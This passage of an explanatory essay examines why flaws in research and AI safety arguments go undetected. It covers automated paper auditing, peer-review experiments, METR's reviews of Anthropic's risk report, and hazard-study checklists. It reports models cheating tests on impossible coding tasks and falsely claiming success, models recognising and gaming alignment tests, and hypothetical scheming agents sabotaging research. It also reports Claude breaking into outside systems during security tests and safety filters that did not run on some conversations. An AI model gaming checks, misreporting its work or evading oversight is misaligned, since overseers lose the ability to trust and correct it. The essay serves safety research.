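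The researchers wrote a short imaginary study that gave evidence for 11 such requirements. For each requirement, they rewrote a passage to introduce a flaw in two versions of the study and deleted the evidence in a third. Their auditing system, ARGUS, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each requirement separately.

| Type of flaw | Versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the text | 22 | 89% |
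| Evidence left out | 11 | 45% |

ARGUS first searches the study for passages about a requirement, and gives no verdict if it finds none. That happened with all six of the omissions it missed. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model the empty section, it flagged all 11 omissions. Noticing an absence was easy for the model once it had a specific question, such as whether the study compares earlier trends. These questions came from the list of requirements, and every deletion matched an item on it. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model would notice that a study had overlooked something not on the list.

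Failing to find evidence in a real paper often doesn't mean that it is missing. Zhang and colleagues compared ARGUS with two people on five economics papers, none of them about climate policy. ARGUS gave no verdict on 22 of 55 requirements, but both people found relevant evidence for 19 of these. On the other 33, its verdict was harsher than theirs 25 times and never more lenient. It had often retrieved a passage on a different subject and marked the evidence as missing.

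A stricter model doesn't solve this. In the imaginary study, Claude Opus 4.8 caught every flaw present in the text, but in 18 of 22 cases it also flagged the same requirement in the sound version.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Human reviewers miss many planted errors too. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average, and 16% mentioned none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no clear difference.

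Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2008 with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers helped only slightly.

The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. Courses on medical trials warn about it. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

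If three reviewers each found a random 29% of the errors, together they would find about 64%, though real reviewers tend to miss the same ones. These figures aren't comparable with the models' scores in *Tampered ML*, because the medical reviewers had no second version to compare and didn't know that anyone had planted errors. But they suggest that peer review misses many flaws, even of familiar kinds, and that scientists must correct many mistakes later, when other people try to use the results.

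### Errors that nobody intended

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that alignment research can't count on later correction. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. At each stage, someone combines the results into an estimate of the risk that the new agents are scheming. The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves, and goes roughly as follows:

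1. Nobody can safely give an advanced model a real chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.
2. People make consistent mistakes in judgements of this kind. Training agents on human approval teaches them to produce work that people find convincing, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
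3. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.
4. The safety estimate can therefore look sound and be badly wrong, and developers may learn this only after releasing a dangerous model.

The estimate can be wrong even if every study is sound, because doubts about different studies can be linked, as in the debate about 99 papers. If ten papers rely on the same false theory of how models behave, all ten could be misleading. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes.

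Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the connection. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin, and Carol writes down whether the results match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but any two together determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can similarly be connected even if no two of them are. Such a connection is another form of global flaw, and it may lie in assumptions that none of the papers states.

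As evidence that current models produce faulty work, they report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But people caught these errors, so the figures are weak evidence of how many errors nobody catches. The argument doesn't depend on a measured error rate, and we can't use it to estimate how likely the failure is.

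Some of its steps can be tested, however. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use agents to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, each as informative as possible. People could read these more carefully and would have fewer connections to trace.

### Research that experiments can check

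The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), arguing that people can check some kinds of alignment research much more easily than others.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | See whether the measurement went up | Making AI models more capable |
| Normal science | Test predictions, examine the data, check the mathematics | Physics, biology and much alignment research |
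| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some alignment research |

People have a good record of judging normal science, so Carlsmith was optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that resemble it. Developers could then use that automated research to improve how they judge the rest. For instance, automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on detecting scheming, or on how a model's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

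He was less confident about conceptual research, where people have a weaker record of reaching agreement. AI assistance might help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, but he thought it would be hard to help average online workers evaluate new research in string theory. He also thought scheming models would make everything harder, because they might sabotage research or withhold good ideas.

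The experiment with the badly named file supports part of Carlsmith's case, because it is normal science and rerunning it with a different file name could expose the flaw. But someone has to suspect the name first, and how much 500 artificial tasks reveal about real use is partly a conceptual question. The peer-review experiments also suggest that science's good record comes more from repeated testing than from reviewers spotting errors on the page. Carlsmith's optimism is therefore most convincing where a wrong result would soon make another experiment fail, and least convincing for a single decision about whether a model is safe to release.

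### A review of a real safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument for such a decision. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, and supported this with eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Another claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", meant that the company had considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

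Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. All three are researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Barnes and Christiano had earlier described obfuscated arguments. The reviewers worked from a non-public version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

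Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but largely for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

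Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how reassuring their agreement is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and reviewers call it low 95% of the time when it is low. If they also call it low 80% of the time when it is high, a verdict of "low" reduces the chance of high risk only to about 8.6%. If they make that mistake only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.2%.

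The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker as models become more capable. METR (2025) relied partly on this argument when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. It also warned that the model might be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious.

Reviewers can find more when they have more access. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

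Flaws are hard to find partly because reviewers have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. A model may score well on alignment tests only because it has learned to do well on them.

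Some omissions in a safety plan are simple once someone notices them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that the August report disclosed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations. Someone had to ask whether any conversations bypassed the filters, since testing how well they recognised dangerous requests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

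### Lists of known failures

Engineers have methods for producing questions like that one. In the 1960s the chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant's design one part at a time. The team combines quantities such as flow and pressure with words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", then works out what could cause each combination and what would happen as a result. A plant with 100 pipes, three quantities and four words gives 1,200 questions, such as what would happen if liquid flowed backwards through a particular pipe.

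This can make some global flaws much easier to find. In the plan to keep a library open at night without staff, the fire alarm cut the power that the doors needed to open. A team that combined "no" with the doors' power supply would look for anything that could cut the power and find the alarm. They wouldn't have to compare every pair of statements in the plan or have a sudden insight about fires.

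But the team can ask these questions only about things on their plan. If the plan shows the doors, the alarm and the sprinklers but not the work the missing staff used to do, no combination of words will lead them to consider that a visitor might collapse with nobody there to help. Someone has to think of adding the staff's duties to the plan.

Checklists of known mistakes have similar strengths and limits. Naming the type of flaw helped the models in *Tampered ML*, and the list of 11 requirements made deleted evidence easy to recognise. After finding the file scheming_test.py, a laboratory could add "Can the model tell that this is a test?" to its checklist. Reviewers would then look at file names in every later experiment. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that a model might recognise a test from something a reviewer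 wouldn't think to check. A proposer that learns to pass the checklist may also remove the listed flaws and keep the others.

Once people know the signs of a failure, they can search far more material than they could read. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those records while gathering material for METR.

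Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The scan could cover so many records because computers can easily recognise a web address, but a model that deliberately did poor research would leave no such sign.
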